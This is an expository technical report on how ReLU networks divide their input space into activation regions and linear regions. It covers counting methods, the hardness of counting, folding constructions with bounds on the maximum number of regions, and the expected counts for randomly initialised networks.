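# Activation patterns and polytopes in ReLU networks: why trained networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum

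## What a ReLU network does to its input space

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Because everything else in the network is multiplication and addition, the network divides its input space, the space of all possible inputs, into convex polytopes (polygons when there are two inputs, polyhedra when there are three) and computes a single linear function on each. Since about 2013, researchers have used the number of these polytopes to measure how complex a function a network can express. Some settings of the weights make that number grow exponentially with the number of layers, but networks with random weights and trained networks have far fewer polytopes.

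### Neurons, patterns and regions

A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The ReLU sets a negative pre-activation to zero and leaves any other value unchanged, which gives the neuron's output. The neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise.

Each neuron in the first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, and each neuron in a later hidden layer receives the outputs of the layer before it. A final layer without ReLUs combines the last hidden layer's outputs into the network's output. Below, d is the number of inputs (the input dimension), L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of neurons in a layer (its width), and N is the total number of hidden neurons.

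For any given input, each of the network's N hidden neurons is either on or off. The list of these N states is the input's activation pattern. All inputs that share a pattern form an activation region, or region for short, if they fill some volume, so a line segment in a plane does not count.

Fixing the pattern removes the nonlinearity. A neuron that is on multiplies its pre-activation by 1, and a neuron that is off multiplies it by 0. With two hidden layers, the network computes

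f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the W's hold the weights, the b's hold the biases, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. As long as D₁ and D₂ stay the same, the whole expression multiplies out to Ax + c, with one fixed matrix A and one fixed vector c. (Mathematicians would say "affine" because of the constant c; most of this literature says "linear".)

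The region is convex for a related reason. A first-layer neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so the inputs that turn it on fill a half-space, everything on one side of a hyperplane (a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3). Fixing the states of all first-layer neurons gives an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. Inside this intersection, the first layer acts as a linear map, so each second-layer pre-activation is again a linear function of the input, and fixing its sign intersects the set with one more half-space. The same argument applies to each later layer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove convexity by this induction and show that it holds for any piecewise linear activation function. Because each region is convex, one pattern cannot occur in two separate places, so counting regions amounts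 to counting the patterns that fill some volume.

### An example with four neurons

Suppose a ReLU network has two inputs, x and y, and three first-layer neurons with pre-activations −x, −y and x + y − 1. These are zero on three lines, which enclose a triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). All three neurons are off inside the triangle, one is on in each region across a side, and two are on in each region beyond a corner. That makes 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. Three neurons have 2³ = 8 conceivable on/off patterns, but all three can't be on at once, because x and y would both have to be negative and still add up to more than 1.

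We can add a second layer with a single neuron, which sums the three outputs and subtracts 1. Inside the triangle the outputs are all zero, so the new neuron's pre-activation is −1 everywhere. It reaches zero in each of the other six regions. To the left of the triangle, where only the neuron with pre-activation −x is on, the new pre-activation is −x − 1, which is zero on the vertical line x = −1. At (−1, 2) this line meets the line x + y = 1, above which another first-layer neuron turns on and adds x + y − 1 to the sum. The new pre-activation becomes y − 2, so its zero set turns a right angle and continues along y = 2. The zero set bends at every first-layer line it meets, six times in all, and forms a hexagon around the triangle.

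Gaines and Bi (2026) draw an arrangement of this kind in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. The ring splits six regions in two and leaves the triangle whole, so the network has 13 regions.

A neuron's bent hyperplane, or boundary, is the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. In the first layer, this boundary is flat. In later layers, the slope of the pre-activation depends on which earlier neurons are on, so the boundary changes direction where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary. It stays continuous at the crossing because the earlier neuron's output is zero where it switches on or off. Hanin and Rolnick show that for all weight settings except a set of measure zero, the boundary is an ordinary hyperplane within each region of the preceding layers that it enters. Unlike a hyperplane, the whole boundary can close into a ring or consist of several disconnected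 pieces.

A fourth straight line would have added fewer regions than the ring, which crosses each of the three lines twice. A straight line can cross each of them only once, so it splits at most 4 regions and brings the total to at most 11. The extra regions of deep networks, when they have any, come from these repeated crossings.

### The shallow count

For a network with one hidden layer the number of regions follows from a classical formula. Draw N lines in a plane one after another. The k-th line crosses the k − 1 earlier ones, which divide it into k pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. The total is 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + N), or 7 for three lines. In d dimensions the same step applies: the hyperplanes already present cut the new one into pieces, and each piece adds a region. Working this through gives the shallow count,

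C(N,0) + C(N,1) + ... + C(N,d)

where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N.

The formula holds for generic weights, meaning all weights except a set of measure zero, which includes those that make two lines parallel or three lines meet at one point. So the number of regions in a network with a single hidden layer is the same for almost all weights, and training generally doesn't change it. Gaines and Bi trained networks with 4 inputs and one layer of 8 neurons, listed all their regions, and found 163 every time, which is 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70.

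Hanin and Rolnick note that when N is much larger than d, the formula's last term dominates and the count is about N^d/d!, a polynomial in the number of neurons. They also note that when N is at most d, the sum covers every subset of neurons and equals 2^N, so every pattern occurs.

One of the architectures in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments has 2 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, 96 neurons in total. With the same 96 neurons in one layer and generic weights, the network would have 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 regions (the approximation N^d/d! gives 4,608), while the number of conceivable activation patterns is 2^96, about 8 × 10^28. If the single-layer network instead had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image of a handwritten digit, generic weights would realise all 2^96 patterns. Depth could not add any regions in that case, so comparisons between deep and shallow networks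 are only informative when there are more neurons than inputs.

### Activation regions and linear regions

A ReLU network can compute the same linear function on two neighbouring activation regions. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function. Suppose the four-neuron network above returns the output of its second-layer neuron. Inside the hexagon that neuron is off and the network returns zero, so the seven activation regions there, the triangle and the six pieces around it, form a single linear region. The network has a different slope on each of the six pieces outside the hexagon, so each is a separate linear region. In total, the network has 13 activation regions and 7 linear regions.

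Neighbouring activation regions merge in the same way in any network wherever a whole layer is off, because the output there doesn't depend on the input. They can also merge by coincidence, when special weights give two neighbours the same slope. According to Hanin and Rolnick, the number of linear regions never exceeds the number of activation regions, and for generic weights the two are usually close. The difference is unusually large in the four-neuron example because switching off one neuron switches off the whole second layer.

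Researchers have not agreed on what to count, though. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that are not equivalent. They illustrate them with a six-neuron network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)):

| Name | What counts as one region | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with one pattern, even if they fill no volume | 7 |
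| Proper activation region | the same, but only if the inputs fill some volume | 5 |
| Convex region | one piece in the smallest possible division into convex polyhedra with a linear function on each | 4 |
| Open connected region | a maximal connected open set with one linear function | 3 |
| Closed connected region | the same with boundaries included, so that a thin strip of boundary can join two sets | 3 |
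| Affine region | all inputs with one linear function, connected or not | 3 |

The counts never increase from the top of the table to the bottom. In this report, "region" means a proper activation region and "linear region" means an open connected region. Stargalla and colleagues trace mistakes in three earlier papers to confusion between such definitions, including an algorithm that counts a different kind of region from the one its author claimed.

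### How hard it is to count

The same paper shows that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions, such as the number of ways to satisfy a logical formula. Computer scientists do not expect a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest members.

This is consistent with the shallow count, which is quick to calculate, because that formula requires generic weights and the hard cases do not have them. In the proof by Stargalla and colleagues, all the hyperplanes pass through the origin, and their positions can encode the edges of a graph. The difficulty is in keeping track of their non-generic intersections.

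Deciding whether a ReLU network has more than one linear region is NP-complete, even with only two hidden layers. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that returns zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and otherwise has a small bump near each solution. Deciding whether this network has more than one linear region is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution.

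Even a rough estimate is hard to compute for networks with three or more hidden layers. A refined version of the construction produces a network with exactly 1 linear region when the formula has no solution and at least 1 + 2^d when it has one. A fast algorithm guaranteed to estimate the count within a factor smaller than 2^d + 1 could therefore determine whether the formula has a solution.

These results for deeper networks apply to the four definitions that depend only on the function computed, not to activation regions. For activation regions the yes-or-no question is trivial, because one first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight is enough to make two. Counting them takes little memory, since a program can go through all 2^N patterns, test each one and keep only a running total, but 96 neurons would require 8 × 10^28 tests. All of this concerns the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues suggest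 that the regions of networks trained in the ordinary way may be easier to count because there seem to be fewer of them.

### Splitting regions neuron by neuron

Practical methods save time by visiting only the activation patterns that occur. Many of the published counts come from a method that works on a slice, meaning a line or plane through the input space. A network with any number of inputs, when restricted to a plane, becomes a ReLU network with two inputs, so the same theory applies.

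Hanin and Rolnick first treat the whole slice as one region, then process the neurons one at a time, from the first layer to the last. Each neuron's pre-activation is linear on each existing region, so they check its sign at the region's corners. If the signs are all the same, the neuron does not cut the region. If they differ, the region is split where the pre-activation is zero, and the neuron is recorded as on in one part and off in the other. If the slice is a line, the regions are intervals and their corners are the endpoints.

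The method is exact and works on large networks. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) describes exact counts along 200 random lines per run for networks of 160 to 384 neurons. *SplineCam* (2023) computes the regions in two-dimensional slices and works on VGG11, a convolutional image classifier. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) shows one such slice through the 4,096-dimensional input space of a network trained on photographs of cats, and leaves higher-dimensional slices to future research. The splitting procedure also works in three or more dimensions, but the number of regions grows roughly like N raised to the dimension.

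Counting the regions in a slice does not give the total for the whole input space. In the four-neuron example, the line y = ½ passes through 5 of the 13 regions. In a one-layer network with 96 neurons, a generic plane through the input space meets 4,657 regions whether the network has 2 inputs or 784, but the whole space has 4,657 regions in the first case and 2^96 in the second. Slice counts are good for comparing networks with each other, or one network before and after training. The choice of plane may not matter much, since region statistics in the *SplineCam* experiments varied little when the plane was turned to a random new orientation.

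### Walking from region to region

Programs list the regions in the full input space by moving from each region to its neighbours. Gaines and Bi's version works as follows.

1. Pass any input through the network, note its pattern, and write down the N linear inequalities that define its region, one per neuron.
2. Test each inequality to see whether it forms a facet, a flat side of the polytope. Loosen it a little, keep the others, and use a linear program (a standard routine for maximising a linear expression under linear constraints) to find how far a point can now move in that direction. If the point can pass the old limit, the inequality was holding it back and forms a facet. If not, the inequality is redundant.
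3. For each facet, flip the state of the neuron it belongs to. The result is the pattern of the region on the other side.
4. Put every pattern not seen before into a queue, and repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

When the program starts in the triangle of the four-neuron example, it solves four linear programs. It finds three facets and discards the second-layer neuron's inequality, because that neuron's pre-activation is −1 throughout the triangle. Most inequalities in larger networks are redundant because the average region has at most 2d facets, but the program still has to test them all.

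*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) uses a similar breadth-first search, and *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) compares such a walk with the brute-force alternative of trying all 2^N patterns. The walk takes far less computation, but the amount still grows with the number of regions. The 2021 paper calls a walk through the whole space intractable for large networks and recommends staying in a bounded area near the data.

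Gaines and Bi completed the walk for trained networks with 5 inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, which had about 5 million regions on average. For two networks with 128 neurons, one with 8 inputs and one with 10, they gave up after 8 million regions. If the 8-input network has close to the shallow count of about 1.5 trillion regions, they had found less than a hundred-thousandth of them.

Rounding errors also affect the count. For 5 inputs and a single layer of 16 neurons, the formula gives 6,885 regions, but the searches found 6,884.87 on average, presumably because a few runs missed a very small region.

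*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest program, a faster one designed to prove that control systems are stable, which requires checking every region of a network. The program lists the regions made by the first layer, then subdivides each one independently using the next layer, so many processors can work in parallel without communicating. On a network with 8 inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, it listed 6,370,164 regions in a bounded part of the input space in under 16 minutes, while two earlier tools had not finished after an hour. Another network in the same benchmark, also with 8 inputs but with two layers of 64 neurons, had only 734 regions in its domain, so the number of inputs alone is a poor predictor of how long listing the regions will take.

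Networks that process images have far more than eight inputs. For these networks, the alternative to slices is sampling, which means feeding in many points and counting the different activation patterns that appear. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes this method among others. The count is a lower bound, because sampling easily misses small regions.

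## How many regions a network could have (2013 to 2018)

By 2013 deep networks were setting records in image and speech recognition, but there was little theory to explain why extra layers helped. Mathematicians had known since 1989 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough. If depth had an advantage, it had to be efficiency, since a deep network might need far fewer neurons for the same function. Researchers compared deep and shallow networks by counting their regions, because a function with more linear pieces can follow a curve more closely.

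In December 2013, Razvan Pascanu, Guido Montúfar and Yoshua Bengio were the first to compare the number of regions in deep and one-layer ReLU networks. They proved that, as the number of layers grows, a deep network can have exponentially more regions than a one-layer network with the same number of neurons. Two months later, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) strengthened the result by showing that even networks with only a few layers can have more regions than a one-layer network of the same size. The proof constructs a network whose layers fold the input space.

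### Folding

The simplest fold uses the absolute value. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a first layer with four neurons can compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), and the next layer can add these in pairs to get |x| and |y|. The points (3, 2), (−3, 2), (3, −2) and (−3, −2) then all become (3, 2), as if the plane were a sheet of paper folded along both axes so that its four quadrants lie on top of each other.

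Every later layer works on the folded sheet. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation |x| + |y| − 1. Its boundary is one straight cut on the folded sheet, but that cut appears once in each quadrant of the original plane. The four copies form a diamond around the origin, so this one neuron adds four regions. If the second layer folds the sheet again, each cut in the third layer appears in more places.

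A layer can also fold a line more than once. Nakahara, Koba and Matsushima (2025), in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions*, write out the weights of the 2014 construction. To fold the interval from 0 to 1 into p parts, use p neurons with pre-activations

px, 2px − 2, 2px − 4, ..., 2px − 2(p − 1)

and combine their outputs with alternating signs: the first, minus the second, plus the third, and so on. At first only the first neuron is on, and the sum rises with slope p. At x = 1/p it reaches 1, the second neuron turns on, and the slope becomes −p. At x = 2/p the sum is back at 0 and the third neuron turns it upward again. The sum therefore zigzags between 0 and 1, and each of the p short intervals maps onto the whole interval from 0 to 1. The alternating sum needs no neurons of its own because the next layer can include it in its weights.

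### The sawtooth

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, repeats the fold with p = 2 on a single input. With three folds, the network is:

- Layer 1: a₁ = ReLU(x) and b₁ = ReLU(x − ½)
- Layer 2: a₂ = ReLU(2a₁ − 4b₁) and b₂ = ReLU(2a₁ − 4b₁ − ½)
- Layer 3: a₃ = ReLU(2a₂ − 4b₂) and b₃ = ReLU(2a₂ − 4b₂ − ½)
- Output: 2a₃ − 4b₃

(Telgarsky's version has an extra one-neuron layer after each fold, which makes no difference for inputs between 0 and 1.)

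The first layer's combination 2a₁ − 4b₁ is a single tooth that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6, because a₁ = 0.3 and b₁ = 0 for the first, while a₁ = 0.7 and b₁ = 0.2 for the second. The two inputs then produce identical values in every later layer, such as 0.8 after the second fold and 0.4 after the third.

The neuron b₂ turns on when the tooth is higher than ½. This happens between x = ¼ and x = ¾, so one neuron creates two new breakpoints and the second fold has two teeth. In the third layer, b₃ switches at ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞, and the output has four teeth made of eight linear pieces. As x moves from 0 to 1, b₁, b₂ and b₃ go through all eight on/off combinations, switching one at a time.

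A one-layer network with N neurons divides a line into at most N + 1 pieces, so it would need seven neurons to produce this function, while the deep network uses six. The difference is small at three layers, but each further layer doubles the number of pieces and adds only two neurons to the deep network. With twenty layers and 40 neurons in total, the deep network produces 1,048,576 pieces between 0 and 1. A single layer would need 1,048,575 neurons to produce as many.

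However, counting pieces isn't enough to prove that a shallow network does badly. Dividing the sawtooth's output by a thousand leaves it with over a million pieces, but the constant function 0 is then within 0.001 of it everywhere. Telgarsky therefore used a classification task with 2^k evenly spaced points, labelled alternately 0 and 1. A sawtooth of full height classifies every point correctly.

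The proof that shallow networks fail compares adding functions with composing them. The sum of a function with s pieces and a function with t pieces has at most s + t pieces, but feeding one into the other can produce s × t. A network with l layers of at most m ReLUs each therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces on a line. Each piece can cross the threshold between the two labels only once. With too few pieces, the network gives the same label to long runs of neighbouring points and mislabels at least a third of each run. For k = 23, there are about 8.4 million points. A network with 46 layers of at most two neurons each classifies them all correctly, while any network with two layers of at most 512 neurons each misclassifies at least one sixth of them.

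Depth reduces the number of neurons the sawtooth needs, but not the size of the weights. Telgarsky notes that the slope of the sawtooth is 2^k after k folds. No weight in the construction is larger than 4, but the weights multiply from layer to layer. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (July 2026) measures a function's complexity by a norm of the weights instead of the number of neurons. It proves that the sawtooth with L folds has a norm of at least (2^L − 1)2^L, however many layers the network has, because the function has 2^L − 1 corners and the slope jumps between 2^L and −2^L at each one. By this measure, depth brings little or no benefit for the sawtooth.

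### The lower bound

Montúfar and colleagues fold a space with d inputs by dividing a layer's n neurons into d groups of ⌊n/d⌋ neurons each (n/d rounded down). Each group folds one coordinate. With two inputs and 32 neurons, 16 neurons fold the x direction and 16 fold the y direction. This divides the unit square into a grid of 16 × 16 = 256 squares, and the layer maps each of them onto the whole unit square.

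The second layer repeats the step, so every small square gets its own grid of 256 smaller ones. This continues up to the last hidden layer, which doesn't fold. Its neurons instead draw n hyperplanes in general position across the unit cube, dividing it into as many pieces as the shallow count for n neurons. This pattern then appears in every one of the small cubes. The maximum number of regions is therefore at least

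⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × (C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d))

If the layers have different widths, each of the first L − 1 layers contributes a factor of ⌊n/d⌋^d, where n is that layer's width, and the last layer contributes the maximum number of regions for a shallow network with the last layer's width.

In the network with 2 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, the two folding layers make 256 × 256 = 65,536 squares, and the last layer cuts each into 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces. That gives 34,668,544 regions, about 7,400 times the 4,657 that the same 96 neurons produce in a single layer. The 2013 construction multiplied the number of regions by only n/d per folding layer, which is 16 here instead of 256.

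Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, get one more part out of each fold. In the 2014 construction, all the neurons in a group are off for negative inputs, so the group's output there is constant and later layers can't cut that part of the space along this coordinate. Serra and colleagues choose weights that use this part too. If every layer has at least 3d neurons, they can replace ⌊n/d⌋ with ⌊n/d⌋ + 1. The guaranteed number of regions for the example rises to 17⁴ × 529 = 44,182,609.

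Folding doesn't require finely adjusted weights. Nakahara and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound for ternary networks, whose weights and biases can only be −1, 0 or 1. Engineers use this restriction to save memory and computation. The proof imitates a larger whole-number weight by copying a value several times and adding up the copies. The copies use up neurons and layers, so the guaranteed number of regions is much smaller than for ordinary networks. With 2 inputs and a width of 32, adding two ternary layers (one with ReLUs and one without) multiplies that number by 25, while adding two ordinary layers multiplies it by 65,536. Researchers have also studied how many regions other architectures can have, including convolutional and graph networks. Most recently, *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) studies Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn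 their activation functions.

### The upper bound

Montúfar and colleagues also gave an upper bound of 2^N, since there can't be more regions than conceivable activation patterns. A far lower bound holds because a neuron's boundary is flat inside each region of the preceding layers. The n neurons of the next layer can therefore cut such a region into at most as many pieces as n hyperplanes can cut the whole space, which is the shallow count for n. So each layer multiplies the number of regions by at most its own shallow count.

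*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) proved that the maximum grows no faster than n^(dL), which matches the growth of the 2014 construction when d and L stay fixed. Serra and colleagues credit a 2017 note by Montúfar with the explicit upper bound, which is the product of the shallow counts for each layer. For the example network, this bound is 529³, or about 1.48 × 10⁸ regions, compared with 8 × 10²⁸ conceivable activation patterns.

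The true maximum for this network is therefore between 44 million and 148 million. The remaining gap comes from how the folding layers place their boundaries. Sixteen vertical and sixteen horizontal lines make 17 × 17 = 289 cells, but 32 lines in general position make 529. Serra and colleagues found the exact maximum for networks with one input, where no such difference exists. It is (n + 1)^L for L layers of n neurons each, if n is at least three, which gives 35,937 for three layers of 32.

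Both bounds grow quickly when the same 96 neurons form more layers. The table gives them for networks with 2 inputs, using the improved lower bound by Serra and colleagues:

| Hidden layers | Maximum is at least | Maximum is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 96 neurons | 4,657 | 4,657 |
| 2 of 48 | 735,625 | 1,385,329 |
| 3 of 32 | 44,182,609 | 148,035,889 |
| 6 of 16 | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 6.6 × 10¹² |
| 12 of 8 | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

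### Why a narrow layer limits everything after it

The growth can't continue until every layer has a single neuron, because a narrow layer discards information before it reaches later layers. If the first hidden layer has one neuron, later layers receive only one number, however many inputs the network has, so all their boundaries in the input space are parallel.

A network with 2 inputs and two layers of 32 neurons can have at most 529² = 279,841 regions. Adding a one-neuron layer before these two layers lowers the upper bound to 1,090. Where the added neuron is off, its output is always 0, so half of the plane remains a single region. Where it is on, each later layer can multiply the number of regions by at most 33, which allows 33 × 33 = 1,089 regions in the other half. If the one-neuron layer comes after the two wide layers instead, the original bound doubles to 559,682. A small layer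 lowers the bound most when it is close to the input, which Serra and colleagues call the bottleneck effect.

Wide layers also lose independent directions wherever few of their neurons are on. If k neurons in a layer are on in some region, the layer's output varies in at most k independent directions there, and no later layer can restore the lost ones. In the four-neuron example of the previous section, all three first-layer neurons are off inside the triangle, so no later neuron can divide it. To the left of the triangle, only the neuron with pre-activation −x is on, so the ring must be vertical there.

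Serra and colleagues use this observation to tighten the upper bound. This doesn't change the numbers in the table, but it matters when there are many inputs. For example, with four inputs, four neurons in a single layer can produce all 2⁴ = 16 patterns. If the neurons are split into two layers of two, the first layer makes four regions. The second layer can cut the region where both first-layer neurons are on into 4 pieces, and the two regions where only one is on into 3 pieces each. It can't cut the region where both are off, so the total is at most 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11.

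Serra and colleagues prove that when a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, dividing the neurons equally among several layers lowers the maximum number of regions. For example, a single layer of 96 neurons with 784 inputs can produce every activation pattern, so splitting those neurons equally among several layers reduces the maximum.

### The argument for depth

Montúfar and colleagues treated the number of linear regions as a measure of a model's flexibility and concluded that depth makes networks exponentially more efficient. Comparing networks with equal numbers of neurons somewhat favours the deep one, because neurons in later layers have more weights. The network with three layers of 32 and one output has 2,241 parameters (weights and biases), while the one-layer network with 96 neurons has 385. But the conclusion still holds when the networks have equal numbers of parameters.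 A one-layer network with 560 neurons also has 2,241, and generic weights give it 157,081 regions, less than a two-hundredth of the number that folding guarantees for the deep network.

It is less clear how much flexibility these regions provide, because a network with 2,241 adjustable numbers can't choose the slopes on 34 million regions independently. Most of the regions are copies, and changing one cut in the last layer changes it in all 65,536 squares. Montúfar and colleagues acknowledged this rigidity and suggested that it might help deep networks generalise to new data. It would be useful for functions that repeat the way the folds do, but the theorems don't cover whether real tasks have this structure.

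Experiments had already suggested that depth might help for another reason. In the same month as the first region-counting paper, *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) reported that shallow networks could learn to imitate deep ones. On TIMIT, a speech recognition benchmark, their deep network had three layers of 2,000 ReLUs and misidentified 21.9% of speech sounds. A network with a single layer of 8,000 ReLUs and about the same number of parameters, 12 million, misidentified 23.1% when trained on the same labels. They then trained a similar shallow network to reproduce the combined outputs of nine convolutional networks, and it misidentified 21.6%.

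On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the match was less close. The best shallow imitator had an error rate of 14.2%, against 12.0% for a single deep network, and it needed one convolutional layer. Ba and Caruana concluded that shallow networks were limited mainly by the methods for training them, and saw little evidence that they were limited by capacity. This is consistent with the theorems about folding, which concern particular functions that shallow networks need many more units to represent. But it does mean that the deep network's advantage on TIMIT didn't depend on computing a function of that kind. Ba and Caruana still needed deep networks as teachers to train their most accurate shallow ones, so depth did make learning easier.

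The theorems also don't show whether training ever finds weights that produce so many regions. Montúfar and colleagues pointed out that a small enough change to the weights in the construction doesn't remove any regions, because every region has some volume. Random weights therefore have a nonzero chance of producing at least as many regions, though they added that this chance may be very small. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that even slight random noise in the weights sharply reduces the number of pieces in the sawtooth.

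Montúfar and colleagues also looked for folding in a trained network, by searching for pairs of inputs that give a hidden neuron the same value. Such pairs are weak evidence of folding, because a neuron outputs only one number, and in a network with many inputs they exist whether or not the layers fold. Raghu and colleagues objected in 2016 that the known constructions were extreme by design and that nobody had evidence of a trained network resembling one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a stronger version of Telgarsky's theorem likewise does not prove that training will find the compact deep form.

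There is no useful lower limit either, because any network has just one linear region when all its weights and biases are zero, as Hanin and Rolnick note. The network with three layers of 32 neurons can therefore have as few as one region or more than 44 million, and bounds on the maximum don't show where in this range the count falls for ordinary weights.

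## How many regions a random network has on average (2019)

Training starts from random weights. He initialisation, the usual scheme for ReLU networks, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to the weight's neuron. In two 2019 papers, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average number of regions in such a network depends on its number of neurons, and very little on how many layers they form.

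### Crossings along a line

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* starts with the regions along a line and proves that the expected number in an interval grows in proportion to N, the number of neurons. The proof considers one neuron at a time.

A neuron's pre-activation is h(x) + b, where h(x) is the weighted sum of its inputs and b is its bias. The neuron switches on or off where h(x) = −b, which is where the graph of h crosses the horizontal line at height −b. A new region can begin only where some neuron switches, so the number of regions in an interval is at most one more than the total number of crossings for all N neurons.

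The bias is random, so the height of the horizontal line is random too. Suppose the graph has slope s over a short stretch of length ε. It covers a range of heights of size |s|ε there, and it crosses the horizontal line only if the line falls within that range. If the probability density of the bias never exceeds B, the chance of this is at most B|s|ε. Adding up all the stretches, the expected number of crossings is at most B times the total distance the graph travels up and down. If the average steepness is at most G everywhere, the expected number of regions in an interval of length t is therefore at most

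1 + N × G × B × t

Depth affects this bound only through the slopes. A neuron in a late layer may have a graph with many bends, but bends alone don't make the expected number of crossings large. Take a graph that zigzags between the heights 0 and 0.01 with slopes of 1 and −1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Its 100 straight pieces cross a line at height 0.005 a hundred times. But if the density of the bias is at most 1, the bias puts the line in this narrow band with a probability of at most 0.01. The expected number of crossings is therefore at most 1, the same limit as for a straight graph with slope 1. A neuron that switches many times needs either steep slopes or a bias that happens to put the line in a narrow band. Telgarsky's sawtooth has steep slopes, which double with every fold.

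Experiments agreed with the predicted growth. Hanin and Rolnick built networks of several shapes for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted regions along lines through the origin and a random image. Before training, the average count was close to N for every shape.

### The size of the boundaries

With more than one input, the boundaries between regions have a size of their own, which is a length in the plane and an area in three dimensions. Hanin and Rolnick give an exact formula for its expected value inside any bounded set K. For ReLU networks it is the sum over all neurons of

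∫ E[ |∇h(x)| × ρ(−h(x)) ] dx

where the integral runs over K, E is the average over random weights and biases, |∇h(x)| is the steepness of h at x, and ρ is the density of the neuron's bias given everything else in the network. (The average counts a neuron only when it can still affect the output at x through later neurons that are on.) This is the calculation for the line again. A neuron is likely to have its boundary near x if h is steep there and the bias is likely to be close to −h(x).

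The formula implies that the expected size of the boundaries per unit volume is at most 2GB × N. For He initialisation with independent biases, there is also a lower bound proportional to N, so this expected size grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. The constant in the lower bound is very small when the biases are small compared with the inputs, because most boundaries then lie near the origin. The upper bound also implies that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by N.

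### From lines to the whole space

The same paper conjectured that the number of regions in d dimensions grows like N^d. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick proved a version of this as Theorem 5. Take any cube in the input space whose side is longer than a certain minimum, and divide the expected number of regions that meet the cube by the cube's volume. Under four assumptions, the result is at most

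- (TN)^d / d! if N is at least d
- 2^N if N is at most d

where T depends on G and B. The limit of 2^N is just the number of conceivable patterns. When there are more neurons than inputs, the theorem replaces exponential growth with a polynomial in N.

The proof counts corners. With two inputs, the cube is a square, and the argument has four steps.

1. The part of a region that lies in the square is a convex polygon, so it has at least one corner. To limit the number of regions, it is enough to limit the number of corners and the number of regions that share each one.
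2. A corner is either a corner of the square itself, a point where one neuron's boundary meets a side of the square, or a point inside the square where two neurons' boundaries cross.
3. Where two boundaries cross, each of the two neurons can be on or off, so at most four regions meet. At most two meet where a boundary reaches a side.
4. The expected number of corners on the sides is proportional to N, by the argument for lines. For two boundaries to cross at a point, two graphs must reach two random heights at the same input. The expected number of such points is at most a constant times the area for each pair of neurons, and there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

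In d dimensions, a corner inside the cube forms where d boundaries meet. There are C(N,d) ways to choose d neurons, or roughly N^d/d! for large N.

This also explains why the result resembles the shallow count. In general position, 96 straight lines cross at 4,560 points, one for each pair, and these crossings account for most of the 4,657 regions. Bent boundaries can cross more than once, as the ring did in the four-neuron example, or not at all. Depth would raise the average substantially only if typical pairs crossed many times, and moderate slopes and spread-out biases prevent that.

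### The four assumptions

The theorem requires the following:

1. The weights have a joint probability density. This excludes ternary networks.
2. The biases have a density even when all the weights and the other biases are known. This excludes biases fixed at zero or calculated from the weights.
3. For every neuron, every input and every power m, the average of |∇h(x)|^m is at most G^m. This limits how steep the neurons' functions can be.
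4. The joint density of any k biases, given everything else, is at most B^k. This limits how precisely the biases can be tuned.

The result also requires that no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks. Hanin and Rolnick expected it to extend to these networks but had not verified the details. Otherwise, neighbouring layers can be connected in any pattern.

Normally distributed weights violate the third assumption as stated, because the averages of their high powers outgrow G^m for any fixed G. This doesn't affect the proof, which only needs powers up to d.

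A folding network with a little noise added to its weights and biases satisfies the assumptions, but only with a very large constant. If the noise in each bias is normal with a standard deviation of one millionth, B is about 400,000, and the limit on the number of regions is correspondingly high. The theorem is therefore only informative when G and B are moderate.

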